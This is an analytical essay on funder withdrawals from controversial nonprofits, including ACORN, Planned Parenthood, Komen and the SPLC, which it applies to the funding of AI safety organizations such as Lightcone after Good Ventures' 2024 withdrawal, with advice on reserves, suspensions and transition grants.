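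How much a funder should learn from an indictment depends on how much it trusts the prosecutors. Suppose a funder initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a charity has defrauded its donors. If it thinks prosecutors are nine times as likely to charge a guilty charity as an innocent one, an indictment should raise its estimate to 50%. If it thinks they are only three times as likely, the estimate should rise to 25%. Just Security argues for giving indictments less weight, citing 90 cases since January 2025 in which courts found they could not trust the government's information or statements. Either way, two other sponsors' freezes over the same indictment should barely change the estimate.

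The funders that returned did so for different reasons. Needmor resumed funding ACORN because it was satisfied with the reforms. Komen resumed its grants to Planned Parenthood after learning how its own donors and affiliates felt. The congressional inquiry was still open, so Komen had learned nothing new about Planned Parenthood itself. Its reversal fits a decision about publicity much better than an information cascade.

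DAFgiving360's predecessor once stopped grants to charities affiliated with the National Rifle Association during an active investigation. The NRA now appears again when the sponsor's customers search for charities, according to the Miami Herald article. So a freeze under such a rule can be temporary, although the article doesn't include why the NRA reappeared or how long that took. According to a ProPublica source, the SPLC has not been told whether it can be reinstated.

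Only the ACORN case includes an exoneration, but it is a poor test of whether being cleared brings funders back, because Harshbarger's report also confirmed the foundations' complaint about management and ACORN closed soon afterward.

A common shock is the simplest explanation for the first exits from ACORN in 2008, the government's exits just after the videos, and Fidelity's and Vanguard's exits in 2026. Fear of association is also well documented. The Census Bureau and the IRS left ACORN to avoid its bad publicity, and a Komen board member said much the same about Planned Parenthood. But such fear counts as contagion only to the extent that other funders' exits add to it, and Komen left first and nobody followed it.

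No information cascade is documented in any of the three cases, but the evidence cannot rule one out. The exits of Annie E. Casey, Mott and Marguerite Casey are especially hard to explain because their exact dates or real reasons are unclear. Those of Ford and DAFgiving360 are also especially hard to explain, because both the news and other funders' decisions were available to them. Dated board minutes would help. One could also compare foundations whose boards happened to meet just before Ford's exit with those whose boards met just after, but ACORN had too few large funders for the result to mean much.

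### The 2015 videos about Planned Parenthood

Planned Parenthood later faced a campaign much like the one that led ACORN to close. In July 2015 an anti-abortion group, the Center for Medical Progress, began releasing undercover videos in which Planned Parenthood staff discussed supplying fetal tissue to researchers. Activists had posed as buyers from a tissue company. The group accused Planned Parenthood of selling tissue for profit, which is illegal. Planned Parenthood said that it had only recovered its costs.

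States including Alabama, Arkansas, Louisiana, Texas and Utah moved to cut off Planned Parenthood's public funding, though courts blocked or delayed several of these attempts. Congress passed a bill that would have ended most of the organization's federal funding for a year, but President Obama vetoed it in January 2016. That month a grand jury in Houston declined to charge Planned Parenthood and instead indicted two of the activists. Prosecutors later dropped those charges.

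Private donors as a group did not leave Planned Parenthood. According to its annual reports, private contributions and bequests rose 26%, from about $354 million in the year to June 2015, which ended two weeks before the first video, to about $446 million the next year. The earlier year was weak, but the new total was also about 14% above the $392 million for the year to June 2014.

After The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a list of Planned Parenthood's corporate supporters, Coca-Cola, Ford Motor and Xerox asked the organization to remove their names from its website. They denied funding it, so these were not clear funder exits. No major foundation is known to have publicly dropped Planned Parenthood over the videos. The $92 million rise could easily have happened despite a few quiet exits, but not despite a wave of withdrawals like ACORN's.

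Undercover videos and hostile votes in Congress are therefore not enough to make private funders withdraw together. The two organizations differed in too many ways to say exactly what protected Planned Parenthood. The videos were ACORN's third scandal in 15 months. Planned Parenthood had no recent embezzlement to explain, it kept most of its government funding, and its donors were used to attacks from opponents of abortion.

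Komen's experience may also have made other foundations less likely to stop funding Planned Parenthood in 2015, since they could see what had happened to Komen three years earlier. No foundation is known to have given this as its reason for staying.

### Research on scandals and donations

Three cases are too few to show whether scandals usually reduce donations, but studies of many charities can. The most relevant, Mayo's *The Impact of Sanctioning in the Nonprofit Sector* (2024), covers 177 charities about which Charity Navigator, a rating website, had published an advisory notice since 2014. These notices report alleged or confirmed misconduct. Mayo compared changes in contributions at these charities with changes at charities that had no notice or had not yet received one.

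On average, the notices had no detectable effect on donations, but donations fell by 30% at charities whose media coverage increased. Charities responded more than donors did. They increased program spending by about 38%, although that estimate is imprecise, and programs' share of spending rose by about three percentage points.

These results fit the ACORN case fairly well. A theft may cost a charity little if few people read about it and a lot if it makes the national news. But the notices are based on published reports, so some donors may have reacted before a notice appeared. Only five of the 177 charities worked in civil rights, social action or advocacy. Mayo also measured total contributions and left the split between government grants and private gifts for later work, so her results don't show how foundations in particular reacted.

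A defunding cascade can also be hard to see in an average. If nine charities in ten lost nothing and the tenth lost half its income, which might force it to close, the average loss would be only 5%. The margin of error on Mayo's estimate for program spending is several times that, and a study of this size could easily miss a 5% drop in donations too.

Researchers writing in The Conversation found that one in four charities with a publicized fraud closed for good within three years, compared with between 4% and 16% of all nonprofits over the same period, from 2000 to 2012. Larger and older charities were more likely to survive, so ACORN's closure was unusual. The comparison does not isolate the effect of lost donations, because a badly run charity is more likely both to suffer a fraud and to close for other reasons.

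The strongest evidence of a lasting effect concerns churches. Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015) gathered data on more than 3,000 scandals involving Catholic clergy in the United States between 1980 and 2010. They compared places and times in which a scandal became public with others in which none had. Most of the scandals emerged decades after the alleged abuse, so their timing was largely unrelated to what was happening in the parish that year. Local Catholic affiliation and church attendance fell after a scandal and did not recover. This finding may not apply to foundations, because churchgoers are numerous and act for themselves, whereas a foundation's staff must justify each grant to a board.

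### Harm to similar organizations

A scandal can hurt similar organizations or send them new supporters. Hungerman found both patterns after the Catholic abuse scandal. Baptist churches gained from it, while the Episcopal Church, whose services are much more like Catholic ones, did not. People leaving the Catholic Church may not have wanted a church that reminded them of it.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy described a survey of more than 3,100 people in the United States and Canada with a similar result. Among donors who had cut or stopped their giving to a charity over a sexual-harassment allegation, nearly 39% said they had also withheld a planned gift from another charity with a similar mission and a better reputation. People may not remember such decisions accurately, and the figure covers only donors who had already reacted to an allegation.

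There are also anecdotes of much bigger losses. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Spillover Effect From Red Cross Scandals Stirs Concerns* (2015), a consultant recalled that cancer charities in Scotland lost up to 30% after a scandal at one of them in 2003. This is only one person's account, but it is a reason to take seriously the suggestion that donors punished the Avon Walk for Komen's decision. One controversial grantee's reputation could therefore affect a foundation's other grantees in the same field.

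### Government grants as a signal

Economists have studied whether one funder's support attracts others. If it does, losing that support might drive them away. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, used several years of tax returns from many nonprofits. He found that government grants increased private donations, and that the effect was larger for younger charities. One would expect this if donors treat a grant as a sign of quality, since they know less about new charities. He found no evidence that private donations affected government grants.

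That asymmetry fits the order of events at ACORN. The Catholic program, Ford and Annie E. Casey had all withdrawn by early 2009, but federal agencies kept funding ACORN's affiliates. When Congress acted, banks and contractors responded within weeks.

Heutel's result is still far from proof that the ban drove foundations away. ACORN was almost 40 years old, and the signal should matter least for organizations that donors already know well. A program officer who has visited a grantee every year needs the government's opinion less than someone deciding whether to send $50. Heutel also studied ordinary changes in grants, which are very different from a law that bans funding to a named organization during a scandal.

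Other researchers have found the opposite effect. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne estimated that charities lose about 75 cents in private donations for each dollar of government grants, mostly because they do less fundraising once they have the grant. A charity that loses a grant could therefore recover part of the money by fundraising more. ACORN tried to do this, but by then it was laying off its fundraising staff.

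In a summary of this research, Andreoni's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* describes another way a large funder can affect smaller ones. Some projects are worthless until they have enough money to cover their fixed costs. If nobody else is giving, a small donor has no reason to start, so all small donors may stay away. A large first gift solves this problem by assuring them that the project will go ahead.

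Suppose an office costs $300,000 a year to keep open and has one funder giving $200,000 and ten giving $10,000 each. If the large funder leaves, the other ten can't keep the office open, so each has a good reason to stop giving. Their exits could look just like an information cascade or fear of association, even though none of them has changed their opinion of the office or is afraid of the publicity.

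### What funders paid for leaving and for staying

Komen's decision cost it far more money than any other funder lost in these cases, because Komen depended on the public for money. The dispute probably cost it tens of millions of dollars in the first year. Nonprofit Quarterly compared Komen with the Wounded Warrior Project, a veterans' charity that was accused of lavish spending in 2016. That charity had raised almost $373 million in its 2015 fiscal year and said it lost between $90 million and $100 million because of the scandal, about a quarter of that total. Komen's cash income fell by a similar share, 22%, in the year after its dispute.

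The endowed foundations that dropped ACORN had no such donors to lose, and there is no public evidence that Ford, Mott or either of the Casey foundations lost money or staff for doing so. Their main loss was probably standing among community organizers, which is hard to measure. That damage may have been brief, since the leader of ACORN's successor group in California was planning to ask Ford for a grant within months.

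The Catholic program did raise its money from the public, and cutting off ACORN only partly relieved the pressure on it. In September 2009, almost a year after the program permanently ended that funding, Vadum (2009) attacked it in *Left-Wing Radicalism in the Church* for continuing to support similar organizing groups. He published the article just before the program's next annual collection. Critics who opposed community organizing in general saw ACORN as one example among many.

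A funder should therefore ask how much of the cost of staying it can actually avoid by leaving. The rule of leaving when the cost of staying exceeds the grant's extra value plus the cost of leaving (*S* > *V* + *L*) assumes that leaving ends all the criticism. If it removes only a share *r*, the funder should leave only when

*r* × *S* > *V* + *L*

Suppose *S* is $1 million and *V* and *L* add up to $600,000. The funder should leave if leaving would satisfy its critics. If they would keep up half the pressure, leaving saves only $500,000 and the funder should stay.

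Sponsors of donor-advised funds fall between Komen and the endowed foundations because they have customers but already own the money in the accounts. So far, the known consequences for them have mostly been complaints, campaigns and political criticism. Jani Rachelson, a retired labor lawyer who could not give to the SPLC through DAFgiving360, called the decision "too safe a position," according to the Miami Herald. Few funders would worry much about that criticism when the alternative is a dispute with the Justice Department.

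There is very little evidence on whether funders that stayed were harmed. Needmor had been giving about $150,000 a year to ACORN's affiliates, or 0.6% of its $25 million in assets, and it had no public donors to offend. The known accounts do not mention any lost income, investigation or boycott. Its director was still defending the grants in the press in April 2010, and Needmor went on to fund successor groups in Texas and Florida. It probably would not have funded them if supporting ACORN had done it serious harm, but nobody seems to have asked Needmor directly.

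The California Endowment also shows no sign of having suffered, and it later helped fund ACORN's California successor. Both funders supported local work, so their experience may not apply to funders of a controversial organization's national headquarters.

Forest City Ratner, which had lent ACORN $1 million, had the clearest financial loss from staying. It was still owed the loan when ACORN filed for bankruptcy. A foundation doesn't expect its grants to be repaid, but it can lose the work it paid for if the grantee closes before finishing.

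### Exits and controversies that go unreported

These cases are in the historical record because the exits were public and had dramatic results, so they are a poor guide to how often controversies lead to exits. Suppose five of every 100 controversies cause a defunding cascade, and reporters write about the funders in all five but in only five of the other 95. Someone who relied on those ten stories would think half of all controversies end in a cascade.

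In 2009 the California Wellness Foundation asked the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a group that monitors foundations, to return a $10,000 grant because it disagreed with one of the group's reports. This exit is known only because the foundation made its anger so plain. Several nonprofit leaders also criticized the report, but no other foundation withdrew its money, according to an article on the website of Atlantic Philanthropies.

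Sometimes a funder stays through misconduct much larger than ACORN's. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 109 instances of misconduct since 1995 by Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Northrop Grumman, which led to $2.9 billion in fines. The three companies still received $77 billion in government contracts in 2007, according to a press digest by McCambridge. The government had a strong reason to keep them because they would have been very hard to replace. ACORN's federal funders could find another housing counselor much more easily.

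Quiet exits create the opposite bias by making funders look more loyal than they are. Chase's commitment to ACORN's housing affiliate expired, and only ProPublica's investigation revealed the 22 charities that Fidelity no longer listed. Public sources are therefore not enough to determine what share of controversial grantees lose their funders, or how many of those losses began with another funder's exit.

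## Controversial AI safety organizations and their funders

AI safety organizations try to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research, policy proposals and public warnings. A few large funders provide much of their money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which investigates and recommends grants. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, the organization began supporting other donors on a large scale only in 2024.

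The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from the grantmaking platform Manifund, estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. Its 2026 estimates for other funders are $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $100 million for Macroscopic Ventures and $20 million to $40 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient would provide a little under 60% of these five funders' total, but probably a lower share of the whole field, because the total leaves out smaller funders. Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that it may have counted some money twice.

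### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

The closest precedent for a funder exit in this field came in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas that received less than 5% of its annual grants. It did not drop any whole program. It said that it had expanded too fast and that each new area took up its leaders' time and energy. It also said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it had already told those immediately affected.

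Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, passed on the news in a forum post with the same title, *An update from Good Ventures*. He apologized to the grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk." His readers were mostly members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

Neither announcement listed the affected areas. Berger gave one example, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which his staff had hoped to explore. A commenter added wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. The withdrawal also affected parts of the rationalist community, a network of people, centered on the website LessWrong, who study how to reason well and began warning about AI early. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the Berkeley conference venue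 Lighthaven, lost access to Good Ventures' money.

Moskovitz replied in the comments that "PR risk" was too narrow a description of his concerns, which many readers had assumed were about his reputation. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were also at stake, and that they were scarcer than money. He worried, for example, about retribution for his work in national politics. He was willing to accept that burden for causes he believed in, but after long thought he was still not convinced that insect welfare deserved money ahead of chickens or pigs. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about insects take over.

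Moskovitz also felt personally responsible for what his money funded. He wrote that he no longer wanted to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then learn that he had paid for it. He did not name the person. Manifest, a forecasting conference held at Lighthaven that month, had drawn criticism for inviting speakers with racist views.

One commenter suggested giving a large endowment to an independent grantmaker, so that Good Ventures could say it did not control the later grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept it. He said people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because Good Ventures had made a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that supported Boudin in later years. A public clarification helped only a little.

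Under the rule for leaving (*S* > *V* + *L*), Good Ventures had a different reason for each withdrawal. Moskovitz doubted the extra value (*V*) of the insect grants. He conceded that he might be giving up something valuable by ending grants to the rationalist community, so that decision rested on the burden of staying (*S*). Most of that burden was on his own attention and sense of responsibility, which outsiders can't measure.

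### The objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, accepted that Moskovitz could spend his money as he liked but thought the decision would do harm. He called it a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, because Lightcone worked on AI safety and still could not get an AI safety grant. Moskovitz answered that he had first tried to be more selective, but his impressions at the time of a grant did not predict which grants he would later regret, so he had to exclude whole categories.

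Habryka also doubted that a donor had to defend every grant. He argued that the public lets billionaires buy yachts without explaining themselves, so it could tolerate some unexplained donations. The comparison is imperfect because a grantee, unlike a yacht, can hold conferences or publish arguments in the donor's name. The Boudin case also suggests that people will hold a donor responsible for a grantee's later choices, even if the donor rejects that responsibility.

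A third objection, from Habryka, was that abandoning the unusual work would reduce the field's total support. He believed this work had attracted other wealthy donors, including Vitalik Buterin, Jed McCaleb and Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz found that hard to believe and thought the movement had been growing less attractive to other funders. Buterin, McCaleb and Tallinn all supported Lightcone, which fits Habryka's account but does not show what first drew them to the field or how many other donors the same work put off.

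Another commenter pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press had concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping. If so, leaving the other areas could not reduce public criticism of it much. It could still achieve Moskovitz's stated aim, which was to be relieved of work he did not want to answer for.

The missing list also led to disagreement about what Open Philanthropy would fund. Habryka wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, another forum discussion, that Open Philanthropy had become very hesitant to fund anything associated with the American right. A second commenter called this false but gave no evidence. A third cited past grants to the Niskanen Center, which grew out of the libertarian movement, and to a criminal-justice project at the American Conservative Union. These grants show what Open Philanthropy was once willing to fund, but at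 least the second predates the withdrawal by years.

Moskovitz said he was deliberately disclosing less because every explanation gave people in the movement more to argue with. That may have saved him time, but grantees had to guess what he would not fund. He accepted Habryka's report that the decision had a chilling effect beyond the areas he meant to stop funding, and said he had not intended it. Congress caused a similar problem when it banned money for ACORN's "allied organizations" without defining them.

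In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy. It would also consider a few smaller areas case by case, but Lightcone remained excluded. The mention of right-of-center policy suggests that there had been some restriction on such work.

### How Lightcone replaced the money

Open Philanthropy was already reducing its support for Lightcone before Good Ventures ruled out funding it. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records an earlier pair of grants worth $4.5 million over two years. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records the next pair, worth $2.96 million over two years, which included a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. Average annual support fell from $2.25 million to about $1.5 million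 before it ended.

Lightcone had also lost its grants from the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Habryka wrote in Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Lightcone had returned around half of that money and spent the equivalent of another 15% on legal fees. Its annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million. Most of that decline began in 2023, so the 2024 withdrawal cannot have caused it, but the withdrawal did remove the most obvious way to recover.

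Individual donors filled much of the gap. Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each in 2023. A public appeal that began in November 2024 raised just over $2 million of the $3 million Lightcone wanted. With further gifts, the following year's donations roughly matched Lightcone's net spending of $3.1 million. About $1 million of that spending was a mortgage payment on Lighthaven that Lightcone had postponed from the year before.

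In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure had enough money to last less than a month. Habryka wrote that it needed $1.4 million to survive and $2 million to continue as before. Its page on the donation site Every.org showed almost $1.46 million raised for 2026, not counting gifts made in other ways. Lightcone therefore replaced its lost income, but its funding is less secure than before because it now has to persuade its donors every winter.

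Rethink Priorities, a research group, also lost support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, agreed to support its insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. A commenter in the same forum discussion about lost funding said that new donors had shown short-term interest but made few long-term commitments.

### Whether other funders followed

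This was one donor's change of scope, and no wave of withdrawals by other funders is known to have followed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed largely by Tallinn, kept supporting Lightcone and offered to add 12.5% to gifts in the 2025 appeal, up to $325,000. The fund had a separate reason to give less, because Tallinn had helped pay for Lightcone's settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate and was withholding half of his later grants until the withheld money covered $1.29 million of the settlement.

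After the withdrawal, a smaller funder, the EA Infrastructure Fund, gave Lightcone a grant. Habryka did not expect another, because he thought the fund's incoming leaders would worry more about being associated with Lightcone. This is the closest the episode comes to exit contagion, but it is a grantee's prediction about a decision the new leaders had not yet made, and they could have that worry without any influence from Good Ventures.

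FTX's collapse may have influenced Good Ventures' own withdrawal. Moskovitz wrote that when FTX arrived, it felt as if the movement would have several big funders, and that he became fixated on the lack of other big funders as soon as FTX was gone. As the only large funder, Good Ventures received nearly all the requests and complaints, much as the last funders of a controversial grantee attract most of the criticism. But FTX stopped funding because it went bankrupt, not by choice. Moskovitz also gave several other reasons for Good Ventures' withdrawal, which came 19 months after FTX's collapse.

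Good Ventures' explanation probably made an information cascade less likely. When a funder leaves without comment, others may suspect that it knows something bad. Good Ventures said publicly that the grantees' work was valuable, and Eli Rose, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote that LessWrong had been strongly positive for his team's goals. A funder that believed these statements would have had no reason to think worse of Lightcone.

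### Attacks on the funders in 2026

Two articles in September 2026 attacked AI safety groups over their funders. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), published by Fox News, reported that critics saw a coordinated campaign of "AI doomerism" behind efforts to regulate AI, and connected it to Moskovitz, whom it described as a Democratic megadonor. Two days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published by the Washington Examiner, said that allies of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, were backing groups that warn about AI.

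Earlier that month, Berger had spoken of the "baggage" attached to effective altruism, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). At least one group under attack expanded its plans. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported on October 4 that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporting on AI, had pledged $10 million in grants by the end of 2027. Tarbell must have planned this for some time, so the pledge is better evidence that its critics had not deterred it than that it was responding to them.

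It is unclear whether any funder has left because of the attacks. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast much higher donations in 2026 than in 2025, but based at least one large estimate on giving through June, before either article appeared. Any quiet non-renewals may also not be public yet, since less than three months have passed.

These attacks use the funder to discredit the grantee, whereas critics of ACORN and Planned Parenthood accused the grantees themselves of misconduct and asked why anybody would fund them. Moskovitz could not end this criticism by dropping one organization, because critics object to his support for AI regulation as a whole. A grantee might benefit more from adding other funders, since it would be harder to portray as the voice of one billionaire or one company.

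### Which lessons apply to AI safety

Komen's losses are a poor guide to what Good Ventures risks, because Moskovitz and Tuna have no donors to offend. If they withdrew funding, the harm to them would mostly be lost work, strained relationships and lower standing among the people they fund. Coefficient, however, now also advises other donors, who could send their money elsewhere if it dropped an organization they admired.

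How the federal ban on ACORN spread matters mainly if the government acts against an AI safety group. An indictment could lead Fidelity or Vanguard to stop grants to the group from donor-advised funds, as happened to the Southern Poverty Law Center. That risk may grow as employees of AI companies become donors. Habryka predicted that Anthropic's staff might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. The size of the risk depends on how much of that money goes through donor-advised funds.

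Even without a scandal, a fall in AI companies' share prices could also make many donors cut their giving at once, if their wealth depends on the same few companies. Stan noted that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on the value of those companies. Stan also reported Berger's estimate that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, provided that Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so.

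Concentration is the biggest difference from the earlier cases. A group that gets most of its money from one funder does not need a cascade to be in danger. Imagine an organization that spends $5 million a year, takes in the same amount and holds $2.5 million in reserve:

| What it loses | Yearly shortfall | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| One funder providing 20% of its income | $1 million | 30 months |
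| Three such funders at the same time | $3 million | 10 months |
| One funder providing 70% | $3.5 million | About 8.6 months |

With 30 months of runway, the group can apply to nearly every funder in the field and wait for the answers, but with less than nine it may have to warn its staff before any foundation board has decided. If it cut its spending by a fifth as soon as the funder providing 70% of its money left, its runway would extend to a year, though it would lose people it might need to win new grants.

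The middle row shows why the number of funders can be misleading. Five funders who each give 20% offer little protection if three of them rely on the same adviser or read the same newspaper article. Some of their money may also come from the same source. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) points out that the charity evaluator GiveWell is not a true counterweight to Coefficient in global health, because Coefficient has given away around $1 billion through it. An AI safety group should likewise ask where each of its funders gets its money.

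Having more funders also has a drawback. A commenter in the 2024 discussion argued that a dominant funder can refuse to support projects that would embarrass everyone else, and that this restraint weakens as funding spreads across more funders. The commenter's example was FTX, whose money went quickly to projects that looked bad. But when one funder dominates, one person with doubts can also cut off most of a field's funding.

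### What grantees can do

Reserves are the most dependable protection. The SPLC's could replace its frozen grants for decades, while ACORN was in debt before its worst scandal began. The hypothetical organization would need $5.25 million in reserve, more than twice what it has, to last 18 months after losing the funder that provides 70% of its money. Few small groups can save that much, and donors who think the next few years of AI development are critical may not want their money held in reserve. A more realistic goal is to save enough to cover expenses while waiting for the slowest grant decision the group would depend on.

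Varied income has helped Lightcone, but only to a limited extent. Lighthaven brought in about $3.2 million in 2025 but cost $3.6 million to run, so it could not pay for LessWrong. Around $1.2 million of that revenue came from one program that was about to move to its own building. Habryka estimated that advertising on LessWrong would raise only about $40,000 a year, while the site costs more than $1 million. Small donors have been more useful, and any critic would find it hard to drive them all away at once. But persuading them takes a lot of work, and Habryka's 2025 appeal ran to almost 15,000 words.

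Early disclosure takes little effort and would have helped ACORN, whose leaders made the embezzlement far more damaging by concealing it. A group that learns of a financial problem, an investigation or a harassment complaint should tell its main funders before a reporter does, and explain what it knows and what it is doing in response. Lightcone goes further than most by publishing its finances in detail, and its 2025 appeal included a critic's recommendation not to give to it. Disclosure can also prompt funders to leave, as the Catholic program did in 2008, so the group should have its reserves and reform plan ready first.

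Separate legal entities offer less protection than they seem to. ACORN's affiliates were legally distinct, but Congress and the banks still treated them as connected. Some of its state groups survived after they set up their own boards and found local funders. Separating before a crisis is therefore most useful, because the separation can then reflect a real difference in control.

Splitting into separate organizations could matter for Lightcone because Good Ventures would not fund an organization that did almost any rationalist community building, even as a small part of its work. One commenter wanted two or three organizations so that donors could support the venue without supporting the website. A split would add administrative costs. It would help with a funder that objected only to some of Lightcone's projects, but not with one that objected to the people in charge.

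### What funders can do

A funder can decide in advance what would make it suspend or end a grant. Vanguard's rule is better than Komen's because it existed before the controversy and requires formal charges, but a prosecutor can still cut off a charity's funding by filing charges, before any court has heard the evidence. A funder could end a grant permanently only after admitted misconduct or an independent finding, and respond to an accusation with a temporary measure.

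Suspension is the obvious temporary measure, provided it has conditions and an end date. Needmor resumed funding ACORN's affiliates after four months, but Fidelity's freeze on the SPLC has no end date. A useful suspension letter would state what the funder needs to learn, who will judge the answer, and the date the grant will resume or end.

Even a four-month suspension by the 70% funder in the example would cost the organization about $1.2 million, almost half its reserve. The funder could keep paying salaries during the review while withholding money for new projects. It could also promise to pay the missed installments if the grantee meets the conditions.

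When a funder leaves, a transition grant gives the grantee time to find other support. If the 70% funder paid a final six months of its usual support, $1.75 million, the runway would grow from 8.6 months to 14.6. Open Philanthropy's $370,000 exit grant to Lightcone was much smaller and would have covered about six weeks of Lightcone's reduced $3 million budget. Berger also invited other donors to contact him about digital minds. Such an invitation costs a departing funder very little and may be worth more than a final check.

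Giving a clear reason also helps, and Komen failed to do so. Good Ventures at least made clear that it was not accusing anyone of bad work. It could have helped more by publishing its list of areas, though Moskovitz had reason to expect arguments over every item.

### The case for leaving promptly

All of these steps call for patience, which is sometimes a mistake. If a grantee's leaders have stolen money or lied about it, each further payment may be misused, as most of ACORN Associates' lead-removal grant was. A long suspension or a generous transition grant would reward that conduct. A funder that wants to protect the staff or the people they serve can pay another organization to take over the work.

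A funder also has obligations to its other grantees. Suppose it gives $100 million a year to many groups, and one controversial $1 million grant does $500,000 more good than the next best use of the money. If the controversy makes the other groups' work 1% less effective, because officials stop returning their calls or good applicants go elsewhere, the funder loses about $1 million worth of work each year to keep a $500,000 benefit. In that case it should stop funding the grantee, even if the grantee has done nothing wrong.

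In this example, leaving is the better choice only if it ends more than half of the harm. The Fox News article suggests it may not, because Moskovitz's opponents still attacked his other grantees after he dropped unpopular ones. The article appeared more than two years after Good Ventures left the areas that many people considered its strangest, and it concerned AI regulation, which Moskovitz still supports.

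Delaying a withdrawal can make it broader. Moskovitz wrote that he had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much." By then he no longer trusted himself or Open Philanthropy to tell which grants he would regret, and he excluded whole categories. A funder that acts on its first serious doubts may be able to end one grant, explain why, and continue funding related organizations.
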